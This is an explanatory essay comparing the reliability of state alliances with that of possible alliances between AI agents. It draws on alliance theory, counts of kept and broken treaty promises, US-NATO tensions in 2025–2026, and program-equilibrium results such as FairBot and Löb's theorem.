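# Can AI agents form more reliable alliances than states?

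## Why fear of one's allies weakens resistance to an aggressor

An alliance is an agreement between separate actors to aid each other in conflict under stated conditions. States usually form alliances to hold off a stronger or expansionist power, and the resulting coalitions often form late or fight with less than their members' combined strength. This is partly because each member has to worry that an ally will fail to turn up when the fighting starts, or will start a fight that nobody else wanted. AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction, could in principle reassure each other in ways that governments cannot, by opening their code to a partner or by proving which program they are running. Whether this would make their alliances more reliable than those of states, or would mostly make it easier for a traitor to avoid detection, depends on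 what exactly goes wrong among states.

### Promises without an enforcer

States deal with each other in what political scientists call anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them to enforce their agreements, as a court enforces a company's contracts. Without one, Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a policy that would benefit every state if all cooperated may bring disaster on a state that cooperates alone. Even states that want only to keep what they have can therefore end up worse off than they need to be. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, and a partner that sincerely wants peace this year may want something else in ten years.

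Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the best-known alliance promise, treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. But each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", so a great deal depends on goodwill. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026), a study of when an ally may rightly break such a promise, describes how Donald Trump's scepticism about NATO has sharpened European fears of American desertion. Trump had suggested that the United States might not defend members that missed their spending targets. A deserted member could not obtain military help through a court.

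A state that faces an expansionist neighbour can balance (resist, alone or with allies), pass the buck (leave others to resist the common threat) or bandwagon (side with the threatening power). Scholars disagree about which is normal. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, examined the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and concluded that states balance against whichever power threatens them most, where threat depends on strength, nearness, offensive capability and apparent intentions. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, thinks bandwagoning is far more common than Walt allows, because many states join the stronger side for a share of the spoils rather than out of fear. John Mearsheimer puts buck-passing ahead of balancing, according to *The Best Defense*, a review of his work in The National Interest.

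The slow response to Hitler is the standard test case. The political scientist Robert Kaufman blamed the democratic process, which he argued delays and dilutes balancing. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of September 1938, when Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds Walt's answer convincing. Neither explanation has much to do with allies, since slow politics and an enemy who is hard to read would delay a coalition even if its members trusted each other completely. But the two explanations leave a good deal unexplained. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union eventually outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1, according to figures Walt cites, so they had the potential strength to resist, but in the 1930s they did not act together.

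### Abandonment and entrapment

The usual account of how allies hinder each other comes from Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), which builds on two terms that Snyder credited to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment occurs when an ally fails to give promised help when it is needed, and entrapment occurs when an ally draws a state into a conflict that the state would rather avoid. Snyder later developed the idea in a book, *Alliance Politics* (1997), using twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914.

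Snyder called the problem the alliance security dilemma. When a state reduces its risk of being abandoned by an ally, it raises its risk of entrapment, and vice versa. If it backs the ally firmly, the ally has little reason to look for another partner, but it can count on help whatever it does and is freer to provoke its enemies. If the state keeps its support loose, the ally has to be careful, but it also starts to doubt that the alliance is worth anything and may look for a deal elsewhere.

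A state's commitment to its ally also affects its opponent. Snyder pointed out that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, but the state needs a firm and explicit one to gain leverage over its opponent. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were alarming Germany. In Snyder's account, he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to reassure the Germans.

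Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weaker allies often face a high risk of both being abandoned by their protector and being drawn into its wars. A strong state can usually refuse to join a war it dislikes, but a weak one that depends on its protector, and perhaps hosts the protector's bases, cannot easily refuse or leave. Their main case is South Korea, which during three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme had to restrain the United States without giving it a reason to lose interest. A state that adjusts its own support for an ally trades one risk against the other, but both can still be high at the same time.

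*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley) examines several decades of American conflicts and finds that entrapment seems to happen to the United States less often than many observers assume. That is some reason to think the fear is exaggerated, at least for a superpower. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government that fears entrapment will keep its pledges vague or decline to make them, and a count of wars leaves out the alliances that never formed.

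### How reliable an ally has to be

Some invented numbers make the cost of these fears easier to see. Suppose a state must decide whether to join an ally in resisting an aggressor. If both resist, the state's payoff is 8. If it resists and the ally stays at home, the payoff is 0. Staying out gives 5 whatever the ally does, perhaps because concessions buy a few quiet years. Let *p* be the probability that the ally keeps its word. Joining is then worth, on average,

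8*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 8*p*,

and this exceeds 5 only if *p* is greater than 5/8, or 0.625. A state that thinks its ally 60% reliable stays out, even though resisting together would give it more than any other outcome.

Now suppose that joining also brings a 10% risk that the ally will drag the state into a needless war, which would lower its payoff by 5. This risk reduces the expected value of joining by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The condition becomes 8*p* − 0.5 > 5, and the threshold rises to about 0.69. The state would no longer gain by joining an ally with a reliability of 0.65, as it would have without this risk.

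Snyder's point is that the state cannot adjust the two risks separately. Say that a loose pledge leaves the ally's reliability at 0.65 and the risk of entrapment at 5%. Joining is worth 5.2 − 0.25 = 4.95, just short of 5. A firm pledge might raise reliability to 0.75, but if it also emboldens the ally enough to raise the risk of entrapment to 25%, joining is worth 6 − 1.25 = 4.75, which is worse. With no risk of entrapment, either level of reliability would have been enough. (Other numbers would leave room for a pledge that works, and presumably many real alliances sit in that region. Political scientists have tried to measure how reliable allies actually are.)

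The threshold also depends on how badly a state suffers if its partner deserts it, which Jervis regards as the strongest driver of mistrust. If the payoff for resisting alone rises from 0 to 3, and entrapment is left aside, the condition becomes 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 5, so an ally need only be more than 40% reliable. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, whereas Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not safely misjudge any of them.

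Fear of an ally does not weaken resistance in every setting. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* models rivals who ally against a common enemy while distrusting each other, and finds that the distrust makes them commit more resources early, free ride less and win more often. The model concerns how much allies put into a fight, while the example above concerns whether to join one. Distrust is so damaging in that example because a partner can quietly stay out. A partner that cannot stay out may fight harder because it fears its ally.

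### Chain gangs in 1914, passed bucks in the 1930s

The two world wars are the usual examples of opposite failures in alliances among several great powers. Kenneth Waltz, whose balance-of-power theory dominated the field in the 1980s, had noticed that a system of several great powers is prone to both. States may tie themselves to reckless allies whose survival they think they need, and be pulled into war when one of them marches. Or they may pass the buck, leaving others to stop the aggressor. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, objected that a theory which allows for a policy and its opposite explains neither. (Jack Snyder and Glenn Snyder are different people.) They proposed that the outcome depends on whether governments believe attack or defence has the advantage. If conquest looks quick, states have to help an ally immediately and unconditionally,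 because it may fall within weeks. If conquest looks slow, a state can wait while others wear the aggressor down.

Before 1914 the continental powers expected a short war. France had given Russia only lukewarm support in the Bosnian crisis of 1909. After 1911 French leaders came to think war with Germany was almost inevitable, and decided that abandonment by Russia was a greater danger than entrapment in Russia's Balkan quarrels. "If Russia goes to war, France will also," Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador. Russia could have held back, since the German war plan sent most of the army against France first, and some Russians advocated waiting. But Russian planners feared that France would collapse too fast for Russia to benefit from waiting, so in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had finished mobilising. The Germans moved two corps east, which may have eased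 the pressure on France slightly. They encircled and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, limited its first contribution to about four divisions.

By the late 1930s the same powers had lived through four years of trench warfare and expected the defender to win. Stalin announced in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not fight other countries' battles for them. He assumed that France and Britain could hold out for a long time without him and that the war would exhaust Germany. When France fell in 1940, he asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

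In September 1938, Hitler would have needed most of his army to overcome Czechoslovakia's thirty-four divisions. This would have left France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west, facing fortifications that were 5% complete, but France did not fight. A year later it declared war over Poland, although Germany had increased its western divisions from eight to thirty-five and its bunkers there from 517 to 11,283. Christensen and Snyder attribute the reversal to a change in British policy. Britain offered no help in a war for Czechoslovakia in 1938, but in 1939 it guaranteed Poland and began enlarging its army, and the French concluded that British troops would come. The French also left the invasion route through Belgium open, partly so that Britain would have to help defend it. Britain still had only four divisions in France by May 1940. By 1941, Germany was getting 40% of its steel from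 outside its 1937 borders.

The beliefs about attack and defence were wrong both times, which fits the claim that perceptions rather than real military conditions drove the alliances. It is less clear that the perceptions came first. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that an attack on the German line would be "a modernized Somme", but told the British prime minister that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that the wish to pass the buck partly produced the military estimates. They argue that the French still really believed defence had the advantage, because a France concerned only with avoiding casualties would never have guaranteed Poland. That seems right, but the theory still explains less of French policy than of Stalin's.

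Tierney (2011) also criticizes the 1914 half. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War, its model case, is not an example of it. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011) that they had only tried to explain why the war spread to the whole continent, not why it began. This section relies on that narrower claim.

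### Doubt and free-riding

These cases mix two problems that need different remedies. In the numerical example, the state wants to resist if its ally does too, and only doubt about the ally holds it back. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if every man keeps his post, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter prefers his share of the stag. Jervis notes that the hunt still fails easily, because when one hunter voices suspicion, the others have reason to expect him to leave and therefore have reason to leave first.

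A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only its own. If both states in the example have the same payoffs, there are two such equilibria in which each makes a definite choice. Either both resist and get 8 each, or both stay out and get 5 each. Better information can move them from the second to the first, because neither has any reason to stay out once each can see that the other will resist.

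Change one number and the cure stops working. Suppose that a state which stays out while its ally fights gets 9 instead of 5, because the ally weakens the aggressor at no cost to anyone else. Now even a perfectly reliable ally is a reason to stay out, since 9 is more than 8. If the ally will not fight, staying out is better again, by 5 to 0. Certainty about the ally changes nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists usually write with smaller numbers. In each cell A's payoff comes first:

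| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, cooperating means resisting the aggressor, and defecting means leaving the other player to do it. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by defecting, and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. This can happen even if the players know everything about each other's intentions. To avoid it, they need something that changes the payoffs or removes the option of defecting. Jervis observes that if the game repeats indefinitely, it becomes more like the stag hunt, because a player who defects today can lose cooperation tomorrow. But because a conquered state cannot play another round, repetition is a less reliable remedy than usual against an aggressor.

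Stalin's policy looks like free-riding. He thought France was reliable enough, so he felt safe leaving the fighting to it. France between 1938 and 1939 looks more like an assurance problem, since a firmer British promise brought it in, although the French were also trying to shift part of the burden onto Britain. Gamelin's two stories show why the two problems are hard to tell apart in practice. A partner who plans to free-ride has good reason to sound like one who only needs reassurance, so information removes doubt only if it comes from a source other than the partner.

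Strong defences reduce the harm a state suffers if its ally deserts it, which lowers the reliability it must demand of that ally, as in the drop from 0.625 to 0.4. But they also make it safer for the state to stay out and let others fight, and this effect seems to have been the larger one in the 1930s.

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or other software. Outsiders have to infer a state's intentions from its speeches and troop movements, and there is only one of each state to learn from. An agent is a set of files, so its owner can copy it, which means many allies might share the same dispositions. The owner can also let a partner inspect the agent or test a copy before signing anything. Game theorists have analyzed what happens when players can read each other's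 programs before they choose. Inspection could reduce doubt about an ally's intentions, but preventing free-riding would take more, such as rewriting an agent so that it cannot defect or no longer gains by it. But whoever can rewrite an agent once can usually do it again. This makes Jervis's worry about successors more serious, because the program that signed a treaty might be replaced within a minute, while replacing a government takes an election or a coup.

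## How often states keep their alliance promises, and why

Political scientists have counted kept and broken alliance promises since at least 1980. They usually look at wars in which a treaty called on an ally to act, and record whether the ally did so. Published estimates range from about a quarter of promises kept to about three-quarters. Much of that range comes from disagreement over what the allies had promised.

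### From a quarter to three-quarters

The 1980 studies measured only whether states joined their allies' wars, and found that they did so about 25% of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) objected that this method counts states as breaking promises they never made. Many treaties apply only to a war with a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many do not require anyone to fight. They therefore compared each ally's conduct with its specific obligations. They counted a commitment as honoured if the ally fought or stayed neutral as promised, and as violated if it stayed out after promising to fight or fought against its partner. By this measure, states kept their promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945.

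Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives an example of why the wording matters. The United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the Americans had limited their duty under that treaty to cases of communist aggression. When Pakistan and India went to war in 1971, the treaty therefore did not oblige the United States to help. (A separate agreement of 1959 did, in Storm's reading.)

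Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied the same rule to a longer period, 1816 to 2003, and found that states kept only 50% of their commitments. For defence pacts, which promise military help to an ally under attack, the figure was 41%. They counted a state as having fought if it sent at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts in their data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on. Allies honoured their pacts in 61% of the earlier tests (about 36) and 14% of the later ones (about 6).

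The newest estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is more favorable. Using updated data, they found that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two centuries. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in pacts with many members, but a few closely related cases drive that result. They estimated reliability for both whole alliances and individual allies, and the two measures can differ considerably. If six members of a pact fight and three stay at home, a researcher could record one broken alliance, or six kept promises and three broken ones.

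| Study | Period | What the researchers counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of 1980 | up to 1965 | Whether states joined their allies' wars | about 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Whether allies met their specific obligations | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, in Storm | 1816–2003 | The same, for all commitments | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, in Storm | 1816–2003 | The same, for defence pacts only | 41% |
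| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | Alliances invoked by war, with updated data | about 67% |

Two-thirds is probably the best single figure to compare AI agents against, because it rests on the newest data. That rate gives little assurance to a state deciding whether to resist an aggressor. In the previous section's invented example, an ally with that record barely exceeds the threshold of 0.625, and falls short once the state allows for a modest risk of entrapment.

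### Alliances that nobody attacks

These figures count only alliances that faced a war. According to Storm, 53% of the defence pacts in force before 1945 faced at least one such test, but only 19% of those in force from 1945 to 2003 did. The modern tests don't include NATO, whose members have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The data exclude that case because the attackers were not a state.

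This would not matter much if wars struck alliances at random, but an aggressor has every reason to pick on the weak ones. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them the allies would keep their word nine times out of ten, and in the other 20 only twice out of ten, so average reliability is 76%. Aggressors have a fair idea of which is which, and attack 4 of the firm alliances and 10 of the shaky ones. On average, allies will honour

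0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6

of these 14 tests, or 40%. A researcher who saw only the wars would badly underestimate how reliable most allies were.

Some evidence suggests that aggressors do choose this way. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets in disputes between states. But it also finds that these disputes are the least likely to escalate, so fewer of them will become wars and count as tests. These two effects work in opposite directions, and I know of no estimate of their combined effect.

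By Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's count, the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945. Storm finds that this rests on five tests. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Two more are the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, and the defence treaty with Taiwan did not yet exist when the first began. The count also leaves out help short of war, such as weapons or a naval presence, even if that help persuades the attacker to stop. It is therefore very weak evidence of whether the United States would defend a NATO member.

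Selection probably explains part of the fall after 1945, but it is less likely to explain all of it. Treaties so vague that it is hard to say what would break them probably explain part of it too. Nobody has measured how often states keep their promises in the alliances that matter most today.

### What changes after signing

Governments give things up to form an alliance, so a government that expects to break one has little reason to sign it. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) reasoned that violations should therefore happen when a government loses little by breaking its word, or when circumstances have changed since the signing. Her data on wars from 1816 to 1944 support both explanations. States were much more likely to fail an ally if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more promises,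 and Leeds argues that both lose less by doing so.

An alliance can weaken when a member's power rises or falls. A state that has grown much stronger may no longer need its partner, and one that has grown much weaker may be unable to fight the war it promised to join. Enemies can also see these shifts, and *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* uses them to measure how much outsiders doubt an alliance.

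If Leeds is right, states meant many of the promises they later broke. Inspecting an AI agent when it signs might catch one that already plans to cheat, but would reveal little about its goals after its power has doubled.

### How real the risk of entrapment is

Evidence on entrapment is thinner, and the best of it concerns one country. Beckley examined every American military conflict in the 65 years from 1948, a period in which the United States had more than 60 formal allies. He found five in which an alliance might have pulled it in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considers none of them clear-cut, because American leaders had other reasons to act or carefully limited their support. In at least four cases, alliances held the United States back from escalating. Beckley attributes most American overreach to "self-entrapment",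 Richard Betts's term for leaders' habit of defining the national interest too broadly.

But the way the United States avoided entrapment is not reassuring for its allies. Beckley finds that, among other methods, it wrote loopholes into treaties and shirked burdensome commitments. He also counts seven cases in which it reneged on a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking someone else, or did both. Those allies might well call this abandonment. So the rarity of entrapment does not refute Snyder's trade-off between entrapment and abandonment. Entrapment may be rare partly because a superpower can pass the risk of abandonment on to its allies.

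Snyder's worry that firm backing emboldens an ally is a case of moral hazard, the economists' term for insurance making people less careful. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay accept that alliances have this effect but argue that it can make war less likely. A state that can draw on its ally's resources is more willing to fight back, and an aggressor that knows this may not start a crisis.

The record since 1945 is less encouraging. In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo (2025) studied defence pacts between pairs of states and found that deeper pacts, those with more precise terms and closer military integration, were associated with a higher likelihood of conflict. The pacts may have emboldened the allies, or states may sign deep pacts when they already expect trouble. We can't tell which from the correlation. The argument that emboldened allies deter attacks is coherent, but it would be more convincing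 if deeper pacts had been associated with less conflict.

### Making a promise believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others can reasonably expect a state to keep even when keeping it becomes a burden. Cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, will not produce one. Governments can instead make a sacrifice in advance that a state planning to abandon its ally would be reluctant to make, or arrange matters so that abandoning the ally would do them more harm later.

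Precise treaty terms belong to the second approach, and strong states often avoid them. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, examined five defence arrangements in the Indo-Pacific and found that none obliges a partner to defend another militarily. In the treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, for instance, each party agrees to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". According to Storm, almost all of the United States' bilateral defence treaties use similar words, and President Eisenhower was particularly careful to avoid constricting commitments.

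Weaker allies can bargain with stronger ones. When the Philippines sought a defence treaty around 1950, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff saw little benefit in a more precise agreement, because one from 1947 already gave them bases. According to Leppo, the Philippine government dropped its demand for larger reparations from Japan and got a treaty in 1951, although the treaty still committed the parties only to "act".

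It is harder to establish whether precise wording would bind a government. In Leppo's survey experiment, University of Georgia students expected a country's reputation to suffer more when it broke a precise agreement, and they felt more committed to keeping one. They felt less committed if the weaker ally then tried to renegotiate. Students answering a survey risk nothing, so their answers are only weak evidence of how leaders would behave in a war.

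Troops on an ally's territory are a stronger signal. They cost money every year, and an attacker may have to fight them on the first day, which would make it hard for their government to stay out. An integrated command, in which officers from several countries plan and direct operations together, also makes desertion awkward because each army comes to depend on the others. It can also reduce the stronger ally's fear of entrapment by giving it some control over its partner's forces. But governments can withdraw troops and leave commands. Leppo also surveyed South Koreans and found that an unreliable partner made them trust the agreement less and want less military integration, so integration may weaken just when an alliance most needs it.

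Domestic audiences can also discourage leaders from deserting an ally. Voters may punish a leader who breaks a public promise, and a legislature may refuse to fund a change of policy. Leeds's finding that democracies break fewer promises fits this account. Nieman and Gibler argue instead that reliability depends on a state's strategic environment and its opportunities to renege, rather than on its domestic institutions. They point out that the NATO members most exposed to Russia are also the most sceptical about NATO's commitment to defend them. If democracies have mostly made promises they were never asked to keep, their good record is another result of selection.

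### Reputation, and what allies look for

A state that deserts one ally might also lose the trust of others. *Previous commitments & future promises* cites work by Douglas Gibler, who found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. But a bad reputation evidently does not always prevent new alliances, because states still sign pacts with partners they have reason to doubt. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* tries to explain why they do.

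American leaders have often assumed that the penalty for breaking alliance promises is severe. Lyndon Johnson argued that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, no nation could trust its protection again. Jonathan Mercer, the best-known sceptic of this view, argues that states get no credit for loyalty because their allies attribute it to circumstances. He concludes that fighting to look loyal is pointless.

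Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, thinks both sides misunderstand what allies are looking for. In Henry's account, a state watches how its ally treats others to learn whether the ally's interests match its own. It sometimes wants the ally to keep a promise to another state and sometimes would much rather the ally broke one. In the simplest case, a state has two allies under attack and enough forces to save only one, so each ally wants the state to desert the other.

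Henry tests the idea on the First Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1954–55, when the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan held territories that Communist China disputed. American officials worried that pressing Taiwan to give way would make them look disloyal everywhere. Archival records show that most of their other allies were urging them to press Taiwan, because those allies feared a wider war. This is only one crisis, and the allies had an unusually strong reason to fear escalation, but it shows that a breach of loyalty can reassure some allies while alarming another.

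The argument also suggests a drawback to perfect reliability. An ally that automatically kept every promise would also keep its promises to your reckless neighbour, and might draw you into that neighbour's war. An AI agent that could not break its word would have the same drawback unless its partners could see and influence its other promises.

### Doubts about the United States in 2025 and 2026

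NATO's members largely accepted Donald Trump's demands for higher defence spending at their 2025 summit (AP, *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year*, 2026). A sharper quarrel followed in 2026 over the American and Israeli war with Iran, during which several European countries restricted American forces' use of their bases. In June, Trump said that he could refuse to help NATO countries in return (Oduah, *Trump threatens to not help NATO countries if asked*, 2026). He criticised NATO again in early July (CNA, *Trump says 'ridiculous' for US to maintain current support for NATO*, 2026). He also said that he had deliberately tested the allies' commitment (Shrivastav, *President Trump Questions NATO Allies' Commitment*, 2026).

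The North Atlantic Treaty mainly covers attacks on members in Europe and North America, so declining to join a war in Iran would probably not count as a broken promise under Leeds and colleagues' coding rule. Trump's complaint makes more sense in Henry's terms, as a judgement that the allies' interests do not match his own.

American decisions about troops in Europe have been inconsistent. In May 2026 the administration cancelled a planned deployment of 4,000 soldiers to Poland, then announced after a backlash that it would send 5,000. In July, Estonia's defence minister disclosed that several hundred American troops had quietly left the country (Apps, 2026, *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries*). NATO officials at that month's summit in Ankara still cited an "ironclad" commitment to mutual assistance. Later in July the United States began a formal review of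 its forces in Europe (Euronews, 2026, *US begins review of its military presence in Europe*).

By mid-November the allies expected the United States to withdraw about 5,000 of its roughly 80,000 troops in Europe, after fearing a cut of 25,000. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) attributes the change partly to higher European spending and partly to the Pentagon realising how much its operations in the Middle East rely on European bases. A law that Congress passed in 2025 also bars the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops without consulting allies and analysing the risks. Trump will make the final decision. These reasons mostly concern American interests, and Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, made a similar point in October when he said the United States is in Europe "because it benefits the US".

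Allies have responded by spending more and making promises to each other. William James, a scholar of strategy, describes the new agreements in *How America's allies can preserve the West* (Engelsberg Ideas). In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they would both respond to an extreme threat to Europe, and pledged closer nuclear cooperation. Britain also signed treaties with Germany and Australia that year, and later with Poland. Japan is developing a fighter aircraft with Britain and Italy. Poland is buying up to 1,000 tanks from South Korea and will build some of its new weapons at home.

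James argues that Australia, Japan, Poland and Britain are strengthening their ties with each other while buying more American equipment and staying close to Washington. He calls this stewarding, and distinguishes it from hedging, or keeping their alignment ambiguous, which many analysts expect American allies to do. The distinction seems fair for these four, although closer ties with other allies would also be useful to a state that expected the United States to leave.

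It is less clear how much the new partners could help each other. Britain could send only one destroyer to the region during the Iran war, and it arrived late. Apps notes that many of the commitments from Ankara, including a nine-nation defence bank and a missile consortium worth $50 billion, will take years to deliver.

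## The view that readable source code would make alliances enforce themselves

The most hopeful view of AI alliances starts from the fact that a partner could read an agent's program before relying on it. Suppose each agent's program makes it fight alongside an ally whose program does the same, and stay out otherwise. An agent then gains nothing by betraying its ally, so the agents don't need a court or a second encounter to punish betrayal.

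Researchers call the study of such arrangements open-source game theory, after source code, the text of a program. In its basic model, each player hands in a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the text of the others and then outputs a move for its player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs, so no player could do better by handing in a different one. The model assumes that the program a player shows is the one that acts for that player, which real agents would need a way to verify.

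The first section's example shows how much this could help. With payoffs of 8 for resisting together and 5 for staying out, a state there needed an ally that was more than 62.5% reliable. An agent whose program resists only if the ally's program does so too never resists alone. If the ally turns out to be willing with probability *p*, the agent's average payoff is

8*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 3*p*,

which exceeds 5 however small *p* is, as long as it is not zero. Fear of abandonment no longer holds the agent back. A program could also limit entrapment, by helping only allies whose own code never attacks first. Unlike the single pledge in Snyder's account, a program can respond differently to each thing it finds in a partner's code.

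The remaining problem is free-riding, which certainty about an ally does not prevent in the prisoner's dilemma. The boldest claim for readable code is that it prevents free-riding too, even if the players meet only once.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that does so appears in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). The program compares the other player's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

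The table shows the payoffs when two players each choose this program or one of two simpler ones. The payoffs are from the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B matches copies | B always defects | B always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A matches copies** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A always defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A always cooperates** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

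In the ordinary game, B's move stays the same whatever A chooses, but here it depends on A's program. If B submits the copy-matching program, A gets 2 by submitting the same text and at most 1 otherwise, because B's program defects against any other text. The same is true for B, so if both submit it, they cooperate and neither has a reason to change.

Mutual defection is also stable, because A cannot get more than 1 against a program that always defects. Readable code has turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with one good and one bad stable outcome. This stag hunt is much safer than the one states face, because the copy-matching program does at least as well as the program that always defects against every program in the table. A player therefore risks nothing by trying for the better outcome.

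The design is weak because it tests a program's text rather than its behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect on each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), that an extra space has the same effect, as does writing "if the programs differ, defect" instead of "if they match, cooperate".

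Two agents that talk beforehand can agree to use the same code, much as two governments sign identical copies of a treaty. Agents whose owners built them separately would almost certainly fail the test for identical code, and an agent that passed would fail after its next software update. In the stag hunt that readable code creates, this design makes mutual cooperation possible but very unlikely to happen by accident.

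### Proving that the other will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must follow from the axioms of arithmetic, which are rich enough to describe what a computer program does. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

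A less obvious result is that two FairBots find the proof they need and cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the search for a proof seems bound to go in circles, find nothing and end in defection. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, and around 95% guessed that they would defect.

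The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. Both programs are written to cooperate if C has a proof, so the proof system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" from their source code alone. Löb's theorem states that whenever a proof system can prove a sentence of this form, it can also prove C.

This does not make every statement provable, because a consistent proof system cannot show in general that whatever it proves is true (a close relative of Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency). For a statement about the weather or prime numbers, the "if" sentence is no easier to establish than the statement itself. It is easier to establish for the two FairBots because a proof that they cooperate would cause them to cooperate.

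Critch and colleagues outline how the proof avoids going round in circles:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that reads, in effect, "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose that S has a proof. The programs can check it, so they can also prove that S has a proof. Combining this with S itself gives them a proof that both cooperate.
3. Programs that find such a proof do cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S asserts, so this reasoning is itself a proof of S.
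4. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages and, in many cases, different axioms, because the proof depends on what the programs do rather than how they are written. The original argument allowed the programs unlimited time. Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length. Such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

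The search for a proof could still take far too long, because a program that tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the programmer can choose the search order. If both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works for programs that expect each other, but a program that meets an unfamiliar partner still has to find a new proof.

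Programs can also cooperate without being certain that the other will. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, so if *q* is 0.95, they both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

### A generous program that betrays its own kind

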